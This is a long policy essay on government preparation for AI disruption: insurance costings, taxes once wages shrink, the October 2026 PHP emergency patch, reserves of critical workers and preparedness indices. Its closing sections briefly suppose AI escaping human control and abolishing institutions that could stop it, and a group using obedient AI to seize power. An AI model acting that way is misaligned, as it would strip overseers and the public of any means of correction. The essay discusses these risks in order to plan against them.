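Unemployment insurance and wage insurance are the best places to start for a government that can't predict when AI-driven change will come. Neither costs much while people keep their jobs, and both also help people who lose jobs or wages for reasons unrelated to AI. A capital fund is the best long-term complement because it covers a permanent shift in income, which the two insurance programs don't.

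### The incentive to work

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and former US senator Phil Gramm argue that more public support would make matters worse. They say such safety nets have failed in the past and could idle millions of workers. Economic theory supports part of this, because a benefit makes unemployment less costly and so weakens the incentive to take the next job.

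How much income support discourages work depends on the benefit. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 which found that unemployment insurance did little to discourage work, and other studies which found that it helped low-paid people find better jobs. Wage insurance increases the reward for returning to work. The evidence doesn't suggest that current American benefits keep large numbers of people out of work, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from payments that are much higher or last for years.

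The objection is also weaker when jobs are scarce. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, persuading them all to search harder still leaves 20 without work. *Resilient by Design* similarly argues that the effects on work are generally limited and matter less if AI makes jobs scarce across the whole economy for a long time.

### Should AI job losses have their own scheme?

Several recent proposals would give special help to people who lose their jobs to AI. For example, AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes "AI Displacement Insurance" that would combine income support with retraining. A separate scheme can have its own funding, such as a tax on AI companies, and voters may accept it more readily than a general rise in benefits.

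Proving that AI caused a job loss is difficult. Suppose an agency has a bad year, buys better translation software that same year, and then lets a translator go. The agency may not know whether the bad year or the software led to the layoff. Employers may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or deny its role if layoffs caused by AI are taxed. And when a graduate can't find a job, there is no layoff to investigate, even though AI may be the reason.

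Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same problem, because officials had to confirm that trade had caused each layoff. Hyman and colleagues could use the refused workers as a comparison group only because they were so similar to the accepted ones. That similarity suggests the test of cause led officials to help some workers and refuse others with much the same needs.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and proposes repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. This is the better approach for basic support, because people have to pay rent whatever caused their layoff. A government can still use information about AI to decide where to send advisers or which courses to fund, because a mistake in those decisions doesn't leave anyone without an income.

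Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has proposed forms of wage insurance since the 1980s. In autumn 2026 he published a costed plan for workers displaced by AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Whether such a plan is affordable depends mostly on how many people find new work and how much less they earn than before.

Suppose 1.7 million Americans, about 1% of the labour force, lose jobs paying $60,000 and soon find others paying $45,000. Insurance covering half the difference would pay each of them $7,500 a year, but the trade programme limited payments to $10,000 per worker over two years. With that limit, the total cost would be up to $17 billion. If another 1% lost their jobs every year, the yearly cost would also settle at up to $17 billion, because each new group would receive $7,500 per worker while the previous group received its last $2,500.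 If many of these workers never found new jobs, the scheme would cost less because it would protect fewer people. Transition insurance for a severe shock therefore needs to be combined with unemployment benefits, and its budget has to include them.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth based its November 2026 programme, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, on the argument that workers should get help now, even though the pace and size of job losses are uncertain. The organisation had already called for higher unemployment benefits that last longer and are easier to qualify for. Its *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) adds that help must arrive quickly, and recommends training for jobs in demand, better data on where people are losing work, and support for the places where they live.

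Most of these measures would be worth having even without AI, so the case for them doesn't depend on when AI-driven change arrives. Better data may be the most undervalued, because a government that learns of job losses a year late has a year less to respond. But *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* concedes that even a reformed benefit system would fall short if AI restructured the whole labour market.

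### What 1%, 5% and 20% would cost

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so each additional 1% of workers displaced means 1.7 million more people to support. Paying each of them $500 a week, or $26,000 a year, would cost about $44 billion a year. This assumes that all of them claim and stay out of work all year. If each found a job after six months, the cost would halve.

When workers are displaced, the state pays them benefits and also loses the tax on their wages. The table uses an assumed wage of $60,000 and tax rate of 25%, which comes to $15,000 in lost tax per worker. It excludes people who are already unemployed.

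| Workers displaced | People supported | Benefits per year | Lost tax per year | Total | Benefits per remaining worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 million | $44 billion | $26 billion | $70 billion | $263 |
| 5% | 8.5 million | $221 billion | $128 billion | $349 billion | $1,368 |
| 20% | 34 million | $884 billion | $510 billion | $1,394 billion | $6,500 |

The last column rises faster than the number of claims, because each displaced worker also leaves the group that pays. If a share *d* of workers is displaced and the benefit is *b*, each remaining worker has to pay

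*b* × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If the share of workers claiming rises from 1% to 20%, the number of claims is multiplied by 20, but the payment per remaining worker is multiplied by almost 25 because fewer people are left to pay. On pay of $60,000, that payment rises from 0.4% of wages to 10.8%.

With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, the total comes to 0.2% of GDP in the first case, 1.2% in the second and 4.6% in the third. The first is easily manageable. The government could cover the second, which resembles a bad recession, by borrowing for a few years. A rich country could also afford the third, but not if it relies on taxing the remaining wages.

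The government would recover some of the lost tax by taxing employers' higher profits. If employers kept the whole $60,000 they had paid each displaced worker, and paid 15% tax on it, the government would recover $9,000 per worker, or $306 billion in the third case. It would recover less if the savings went to foreign AI companies.

### Where insurance becomes redistribution

The 20% case can be insurance rather than redistribution, even though it is expensive. Suppose a different, randomly chosen 20% of workers were out of work each year. Over a 40-year career, the average person would receive $208,000 during eight years out of work and pay in the same amount over the other 32 years, at $6,500 a year. On average, people would get back what they paid in, at the times they needed it most.

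If the same 20% of people never work again, each receives $26,000 a year for 40 years, or $1.04 million, while everyone else pays $260,000 over the same period and receives nothing. The yearly budget is the same, but money now moves permanently from one group to another. The scheme becomes redistribution when people can tell in advance who will claim and who will pay.

A government therefore has a better chance of winning broad support for a scheme that covers permanent losses if it acts before anyone knows whose work AI will replace. At that point, accountants and nurses both have a selfish reason to join. Once accountants are losing their jobs and nurses aren't, nurses would have to join out of generosity.

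Time limits and job-search requirements for unemployment benefits make sense when most people will find another job, but they punish people for nothing if there are no jobs to find. *Resilient by Design* therefore proposes two tiers of support. The first, for a temporary rise in unemployment, extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance. The second guarantees an income if joblessness becomes widespread and persistent.

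It is hard to decide when to move from temporary support to permanent measures, because a long recession and the start of a permanent decline look alike at first. Anthropic avoids part of the problem in its policy proposals by basing them only on AI that exists today or should arrive within about a year. It says the aim is to "buy time" for workers and governments to adapt. That horizon is reasonable for temporary support, but a government that planned only a year ahead would never start a capital fund.

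### When taxes on wages shrink

When a state relies on wage taxes, a shock that raises benefit claims also reduces the revenue available to pay them. Suppose a national income of 100 consists of 60 in wages, taxed at 30%, and 40 in profits, taxed at 15%. Revenue is 18 + 6 = 24. If half the wages become profits, revenue falls to 9 + 10.5 = 19.5. The government could restore it by raising the tax on profits to 21.4%. Revenue would also recover at existing rates if AI made the economy 23% larger, although public spending tends to grow with the economy.

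Owners can avoid a higher tax on profits more easily than workers can avoid a tax on wages, because they can move their capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect capital taxes to work properly only if countries cooperate, which they have often struggled to do.

Taxes on consumption are an alternative, because they are harder to avoid by moving a factory. Growiec and colleagues report that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood found these taxes could raise most of the revenue while wages' share of income is falling. A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage investment, since people pay it only when they spend.

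A consumption tax protects revenue better when owners spend more of their income. In the example, suppose workers spend everything, owners spend half, and the tax is 30% of spending. Revenue then falls from 24 to 19.5, a drop of 19%, just as it does when the state taxes incomes. If owners spend four-fifths, revenue falls from 27.6 to 25.8, a drop of 7%. The state collects tax on the owners' savings when they eventually spend them, unless they do so abroad. Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from the poor, so they need to come with benefits that return some of the money.

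Korinek and Lockwood see a limit to taxing human consumption. If AI systems eventually use much of the economy's output for other purposes, such as building more computers, the tax will miss that output. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

Taxing AI seems the obvious answer, and such a tax could take many forms. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in The American Prospect for a tax whose rate would adjust until it funds as many jobs as AI eliminates. He regards slower adoption as partly a benefit. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens 2026) describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which companies are caught in an automation race that hurts them all but that none can leave on its own. A tax on automation would make each company pay for the harm it does to others.

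But a tax can't both stop automation and raise a lot of money from it. If a company kept its staff to avoid Casar's tax, the government would collect nothing from that company. A government has to decide which it wants before it sets the rate.

Growiec and colleagues argue that it also matters which part of AI a government taxes. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots, and mental work, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the mental work and companies can copy the AI cheaply, mental work is no longer scarce. The supply of chips and robots then limits growth, and their owners receive nearly all the income.

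A *token tax*, which charges for each small piece of text an AI model processes, would therefore raise less and less of what the state needs. Taxes on the income from chips and robots, or public ownership of them, would keep working. The survey also includes a proposal for the state to sell permits to build computing power and robots, and to share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would find the permits harder to evade because they would have to pay before building anything.

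The model leaves out how companies compete, and it describes the economy's end state better than the path to it. Growiec and colleagues say AI software's share of income may soar before it shrinks. If it does, a token tax could raise useful sums while governments are struggling to pay for the transition, even if it later became irrelevant.

Land and energy are easier to tax than software, since nobody can move land abroad and electricity meters already exist. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so even a very high tax on them couldn't replace most taxes on wages.

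### Countries without the companies or the credit

A country can lose jobs to AI without having any of the companies that profit from it. In the Philippines, call centres and similar businesses employ well over a million people, largely to serve foreign customers. If those customers switch to AI, the country loses the wages, the taxes on them and the foreign currency, while the profits go to companies elsewhere. The Philippine government couldn't recover anything like the $9,000 per worker in the American example.

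Growiec and colleagues show why inequality figures could hide such a loss. When income from capital and AI goes abroad, incomes at home may become more equal, but only because the country as a whole is poorer.

Such a country can still use a consumption tax to tax what its residents buy, including foreign AI services. One plan in the survey would have large companies contribute to a public fund in proportion to their sales in each country. That would help a country whose people use a lot of AI, but it would do little for the Philippines if the customers it lost were in America.

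A public fund can also buy shares in the foreign companies that stand to gain, as Norway's does with its oil money. Growiec and colleagues' model omits income from investments abroad, which makes these countries' prospects look worse than they need be. But the countries that most need such a fund often have no savings to put in it, and borrowing at high interest to buy technology shares would be reckless.

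Borrowing to cover a temporary shock is also harder for a poor country. At a real interest rate of 10%, a loan of 3% of GDP costs 0.3% of GDP a year in interest, five times as much as at 2%. Lenders may refuse if the shock hits many countries at once, so the country has to keep its debt low beforehand or rely on help from abroad.

Unemployment insurance misses most workers in countries where few people have a formal employer. Cash payments can reach more of them. In 2020 Togo sent pandemic aid to hundreds of thousands of people by mobile phone, using its voter register to confirm their identities. Building a register and a payment system costs little compared with the money paid out in benefits, and a government can also use them after a flood or a failed harvest.

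A state with a payment system still needs money to pay out. Growiec and colleagues cite the argument that the world would need a globally run basic income if machines could do all the work. No institution today has the power to tax AI profits in one country and pay them out in another, and the countries that would receive most of the profits would have to agree to create one.

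## What a state can protect: essential services and the ability to respond

A state can pay benefits only while its payment system works. American states came close to a breakdown in spring 2020, when 24 million people lost their jobs because of the pandemic. Many states' unemployment systems were written in COBOL, a computer language from 1959 that few young programmers had learned. The states had the legal authority to pay, but not enough people who understood the software. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep the systems running.

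AI could create the same weakness in other services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that as AI takes over work in power, transport and communications, people will have fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to attacks ever since. AI and these services also depend on each other. If engineers need AI to restart a power grid, and the AI's data centre needs power from that grid, they may struggle to end a blackout that outlasts the fuel for the data centre's backup generators.

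### The working parts of preparedness

Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses in 200 hospitals starts making mistakes after an update. The health ministry needs people who can tell whether reports of errors are credible, and a way to reproduce the fault. It has to find out from the company what changed and which hospitals have the new version. Someone needs the legal authority to order the system withdrawn, and everyone involved has to know who that is at any hour. The hospitals also need enough pharmacists to set the doses by hand.

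The lead times in the table are rough judgements for a government that starts with little.

| Part | What it does in an emergency | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand the technology | Judge warnings and advise on what to do | Two to five years to build a team, or months to borrow experts |
| Means of testing | Reproduce a fault and check that the repair works | One to two years, then constant upkeep |
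| Information from companies | Shows what changed and who is affected | Months by agreement, several years by law |
| Legal authority | Lets officials order a shutdown or spend money | One to three years |
| Rehearsed plans | Settle who decides and whom to call | Six months to a year, then regular practice |
| Spare capacity | Keeps a reduced service running | A year for equipment, up to ten for skilled staff |

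Tests need to be updated as AI improves. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often stop being useful within two years, and that developers may have trained their systems on the questions. They recommend tests that change regularly and stay secret. They also explain why it is hard to get companies to share information voluntarily. A laboratory that reports how much of its research AI now does may help its competitors or attract regulators, so each laboratory prefers that the others report first.

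One weak part can make the whole response fail. If a response needs all six parts, and each works 90% of the time independently of the rest, the response works only 53% of the time (0.9^6). If one of the six works only 30% of the time, the response works 18% of the time. Doubling the reliability of that part doubles the chance of success, while perfecting one of the others raises it only to 20%. These figures are too pessimistic because officials can improvise around some gaps, but they show why a ministry should look for its weakest part before improving parts that already work well.

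A government can misuse the legal authority to shut down systems or seize data. Expiry dates and court review reduce that danger without slowing the first response much.

### The emergency repair of PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Many of its maintainers are volunteers, and a small nonprofit, the PHP Foundation, pays some of the others. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker without a password run commands on a website's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account of what happened.

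The amount of warning people had before the repair depended on who they were.

| Who | What they learned | Time before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's security team | First signs of one flaw, in 2024 | About two years |
| PHP's security team | Report of a working attack, on 11 August | 71 days |
| The largest web hosts and software distributors | Confidential notice and an early copy of the repair | Weeks |
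| Everyone else | Leaked reference numbers, on 20 October | Less than 23 hours |

The longest warning was the least useful. A developer found the first signs of the flaw while fixing a problem from a security audit, but nobody could show how an attacker would exploit it. The team considered several repairs, but each would have broken existing software or created a new weakness. It decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. It also had other flaws to fix whose impact was already clear. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

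AI made the theoretical danger practical. In August the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's models, reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. AI also adds to the maintainers' work. Between July and October they disclosed 15 flaws but had to work through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

Advance notice worked until two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online and Calif published a demonstration video by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that another firm, Chainguard, released software containing the repair too early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws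 That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the repair came out, so some attackers already knew something about the flaws.

The ability to install the repair varied widely. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), one consultancy had protected its first client about 30 minutes after the release. But the volunteers who prepare PHP for several widely used versions of Linux had to interrupt their holidays, and InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all. Those operators needed an up-to-date list of their software, which takes little effort to keep and would help in any security emergency.

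Organisations that couldn't install the fix quickly could disconnect their systems. Gore-Langton's *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Netherlands shut off DigiD, the login for Dutch public services, along with parliament's website. The national cyber security centre also took down its own site, where people might have looked for advice. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) adds that Britain, France and Finland suspended some services, but most countries seem to have done less. The Dutch security expert Bert Hubert attributes his country's speed to close links between specialists, journalists and officials.

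Shutting down an online service can be sensible even when an attack is unlikely. If a day offline costs €2 million and a breach would cost €500 million, closing for the day is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 0.4 percentage points. But the harm from closing depends on preparation. A tax office that can extend deadlines and take phone calls loses far less than a hospital that can't admit patients without its website.

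The mass attacks that many people feared didn't come in the first days. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the confidential notice to large hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The American cyber security agency confirmed successful attacks by 27 October (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one by a group with suspected links to China. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in what appears to be the same campaign, with targets in four countries.

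By December some people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A quiet outcome doesn't settle the question, because it could result from either a good response or an exaggerated danger. The confirmed attacks show that the danger was real, and it hasn't ended. Kaspersky, which sells security software, counted nearly 30 million servers without the repair two weeks later (*PHP2Shell*, 2026). Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive it, partly because many run versions of PHP that the maintainers no longer support.

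More money for maintenance would have been a cheap precaution. PHP Architect reports a suggestion that governments and companies that rely on PHP each give the PHP Foundation $50,000 a year. A hundred contributors would provide $5 million a year, which could pay for several full-time specialists to work on flaws that still look theoretical. They might not have fixed this flaw in 2024, because the team lacked agreement as well as time.

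### A reserve of critical workers

Price, a researcher at RAND, fears that mistaken forecasts could leave many occupations short of skilled workers, as has happened with the programming language COBOL. Students won't spend years and thousands of dollars learning a skill if they expect machines to replace it. Employers and governments that expect permanent automation may stop training people. If the automation then comes late or works badly, too few people will be able to do essential work. Price therefore proposes programmes to train people, record their knowledge and keep their skills fresh, which together would act as a reserve force for essential occupations.

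The shortage would take years to show. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers with 40-year careers. Each year, 2,500 retire and 2,500 newly trained people replace them. If the supply of new workers stops, the occupation still has 90,000 experienced people after four years, and nobody may notice a problem. If employers notice after ten years and training takes another five, the workforce will have fallen to 62,500 before the first new worker qualifies. By then, many of the people who could have trained new workers will have retired.

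The United States already has a similar reserve for medicine, the National Disaster Medical System. Its teams reinforce hospitals when a disaster overwhelms local services, according to *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) from ASPR, the federal agency that runs the system. Nurses on these teams can keep up their skills in their ordinary jobs, but a reservist whose occupation AI had taken over would have no such job and would slowly lose the skill the reserve was paying for. Planners can also count the same nurse as both hospital staff and a reservist, although in a national emergency the hospital may need that nurse as much as the disaster team does.

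Price's article doesn't estimate the cost, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a reserve of 10,000 people trains for two weeks a year, at $2,000 a week in pay plus $3,000 each for instructors and equipment. Training would cost $7,000 per person, or $70 million a year. The reserve would also have to replace 250 people a year. If it had to train them all itself, at $200,000 each, that would add $50 million a year. A reserve is therefore cheapest while an occupation still has plenty of experienced workers to recruit.

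States might be able to pay for a small trial of a reserve from existing funds. FAS's *Emerging Technology* recommends that governors use part of their federal training money for young AI specialists in state agencies. Governors can set aside up to 15% of that money for statewide activities. New Jersey's allocation for 2023 was $86 million, so its limit was $12.9 million, enough to keep about 1,800 reservists in practice at $7,000 each. Spending the full amount this way would leave nothing for the other activities it supports, and officials would have to check that a reserve qualifies.

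Where an occupation still exists, having its workers regularly do tasks without automation may be better than keeping a separate reserve. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could erode their skills. A hospital could similarly have its pharmacists set doses without AI one day a month. Patients might get worse care on those days if the AI is more accurate, so practising on past cases may be safer.

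A government could test the reserve by calling it up without notice. If 60% of 10,000 listed reservists report within two days, and 70% of those can still do the job, the real reserve is 4,200. A stronger test would be to switch off the AI in one water company for a supervised weekend and measure how well the reservists run it. The government could also introduce the scheme in randomly chosen regions first and compare their performance in drills with that of the other regions.

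Some of the money spent on a reserve of trained people would be wasted if AI proved reliable and they never had to take over. A reserve is still a better bet than training a whole generation for jobs that may disappear, because it needs only enough people to keep a reduced service running. But young people will join only if the pay is worth their time, whatever happens to the occupation.

### Measuring preparedness beforehand

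In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the first Global Health Security Index. It rated 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, using 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, plans and health care. The average score was 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.

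COVID-19 began to spread within months. The World Health Organization later estimated that the United States had more than 900,000 *excess deaths* in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Early studies found that high-scoring countries had done no better than others, and some found they had done worse.

Those comparisons were unfair in two ways. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, and rich countries with high scores tend to have old populations. Countries with weak health systems also failed to record many deaths. Suppose an old country has 200 deaths per 100,000 people when we would expect 250 given its age structure, while a young country has 100 when we would expect 80. The old country has done better, because its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8, against 1.25 for the young country. But if the young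 country records only 30 of its 100 deaths, the old country's recorded death rate will be nearly seven times as high.

In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues published a reanalysis in BMJ Global Health that corrected for both problems. They found that countries with higher scores had lower death ratios after allowing for national income. The result held with one set of estimates of excess deaths but disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Several of the researchers had also helped produce the index.

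Another large study, by Bollyky and colleagues in The Lancet in 2022, compared 177 countries and, after allowing for age and other differences, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections. Trust may partly reflect something else, such as competent government, and nobody knows how to raise trust quickly.

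The index probably measured something useful, but it did not predict well which countries would cope, perhaps partly because it averaged its parts. A country with full marks on five equally weighted parts and zero on the sixth would score 83 out of 100, even if the sixth measured whether its government would use the other five. The United States had excellent laboratories but ranked near the bottom on access to health care. An index of readiness for AI would have the same problem if it scored countries on having a testing institute and a written plan but not on whether ministers would act on a warning.

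Exercises can reveal some of what a checklist misses. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Britain. The official report concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, and pointed to the limited capacity of social care. Britain still came second in the index three years later. The exercise did little to fix the weaknesses it found, since Britain had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

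Planners can also use an exercise to compare levels of preparation. Domestic Preparedness' *MILITARY ARCHIVES* describes one in Chicopee, Massachusetts, about an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics. Participants worked through the event twice, once with the city's actual preparations and once with moderately better ones, and the outcomes were very different. This comparison is useful because everything else about the city stays the same. But the organisers have to assume how much each preparation would help, so the result partly depends on those assumptions.

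The best measures of an organisation's ability to respond record what it actually does. Every routine software update is practice for an emergency like the one in October. A ministry can time how long it takes to find all its affected systems, install the update and confirm that it worked. If this normally takes three weeks, the minister should not expect it to take a day in a crisis, even if that is the written plan.

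### What governments have in place

By late 2026 several governments have experts who test advanced AI, but few have the means to respond on a large scale. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading companies' models. Sarma and colleagues want governments to expand this testing and keep it independent of the companies. The British institute works largely through agreements with companies, which made it quick to set up but leaves it dependent on their cooperation.

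The European Union has more legal authority. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and from August 2026 the European Commission can demand information and impose fines. These duties mainly concern models offered in Europe, so they help less against a dangerous capability that first appears inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

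The EU has a computer emergency team, CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, and a Cybersecurity Reserve of private firms contracted to help member states on request. The reserve's budget is €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 members. That could pay for specialists to handle a few serious incidents, but not simultaneous attacks on hospitals across the continent.

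The United States has far more experts, most of whom work outside government. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* reviews the legal routes for bringing them into government and finds that none would provide enough people fast enough in a crisis. It recommends a National AI Reserve Corps of specialists who already have security clearance, along with contracts agreed in advance. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, which was to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The program adds to the government's everyday expertise but doesn't create a pool of people to call up in an emergency.

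American utilities and hospitals are also unevenly defended. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) brought together volunteers for a 100-day effort to help essential services that lack the money, information or incentives to defend themselves. It is a useful stopgap, but a small-town water company will still need help after the 100 days end.

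Singapore relies more on compulsory preparation. Its Cybersecurity Act requires operators of essential computer systems to report incidents, commission regular audits and take part in exercises when the authorities ask. The government also runs a yearly national exercise in which schools and businesses practise coping with disruptions such as power cuts. A small, wealthy city-state can organise this more easily than a large federation.

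South Korea shows that an advanced state can still lack spare capacity. It opened an AI safety institute in 2024 and has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. But in September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre shut down 647 public systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which the government had not backed up elsewhere. The fire did not involve AI, but a successful AI-assisted attack on the same building could have done similar damage.

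### What can wait for more capable AI

If AI will soon be much better at solving problems, a government might be wise to leave some problems until then. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse accept this, assuming that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, will be *aligned*, meaning that it does what its developers intended. A problem can wait if it will arise only after this AI is available to help, and if waiting doesn't close off the best solutions.

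Some dangers may arrive before AI can help counter them. An AI system that can help design a weapon may exist years before one that can organise a defence. Some opportunities to act are also temporary. Early decisions set precedents, for example on whether AI systems can have rights or who may claim resources in space. Agreements to share power are easier to reach while nobody knows who will lead in AI, because each side might need the protection. Once one country is far ahead, it has less reason to sign.

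Another reason to start early is that a new regulator needs years for legislation, recruitment and training, and more capable AI would do little to shorten that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to begin reforming slow institutions now, and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI. Other preparations would make help from AI available sooner or to more people.

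"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of slow decisions with a thought experiment in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

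The case for urgency assumes that AI will be able to replace human researchers fairly soon, that the extra research will produce new technology quickly instead of being delayed by slow experiments, and that human institutions will remain much slower than the technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions will limit how fast AI spreads, governments will have time to learn from mistakes, and rules drafted today for superintelligence may be useless or harmful.

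People who expect AI to escape human control would put all the effort into alignment, because if AI does escape, even careful laws on space or AI rights will make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this treats the future as all or nothing. Even if alignment were solved, a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power. Their reply is a convincing reason to work on more than one problem, but it doesn't show how to divide the effort.

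A government that acts early also acts with the least knowledge, and a bad precedent may be as hard to undo as a good one. This is a strong objection to detailed rules for property in space, because almost nothing is known about what people will want to do there. It matters little for training officials or shortening procurement, which would be useful even if superintelligence never came. The government can also leave the content of some rules open and settle only who will decide them and how.

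### Harms that resilience cannot absorb

Essential services can recover from an attack if enough survives to repair the damage and there is time to do it. Neighbouring hospitals can take patients from one that has lost its computers, unless the same attack hits them all. Time matters because disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, as *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns. A hospital that needs three weeks to recover from an attack will never fully recover if it is attacked every two weeks.

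Some harms destroy the means of recovery. Courts and elections normally correct an abuse of power, but a group that used AI to take permanent control of a country could abolish both. An AI system that had escaped human control might do the same to any institution able to stop it. In an engineered pandemic, stocks of masks and quick vaccine production could save many lives, but a lethal enough disease could kill the people who run the response.

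A state needs to prevent such harms, but some preventive measures conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties, so that no single group can dominate. But wider access also lets more people use AI to design weapons. Governments could reduce this conflict by giving many organisations access to AI's general abilities while restricting the few most dangerous abilities, if testers can tell them apart.

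A country can't prevent a global catastrophe by restraining only its own laboratories. If ten countries each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing one, the total risk is 9.6% a year. If one country removes its own risk, the total falls only to 8.6%, while it would fall to 4.9% if all ten agreed to halve theirs. The country that acts alone also bears the full burden of restraint and may fall behind its rivals, so even a government that fears the danger may wait for the others.

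Such agreements are easier to keep if members can check on each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. Inspectors for an AI agreement could count advanced chips and visit large data centres. But a dangerous model can fit on a few disks, so once somebody had stolen or published it, inspectors could not find every copy.
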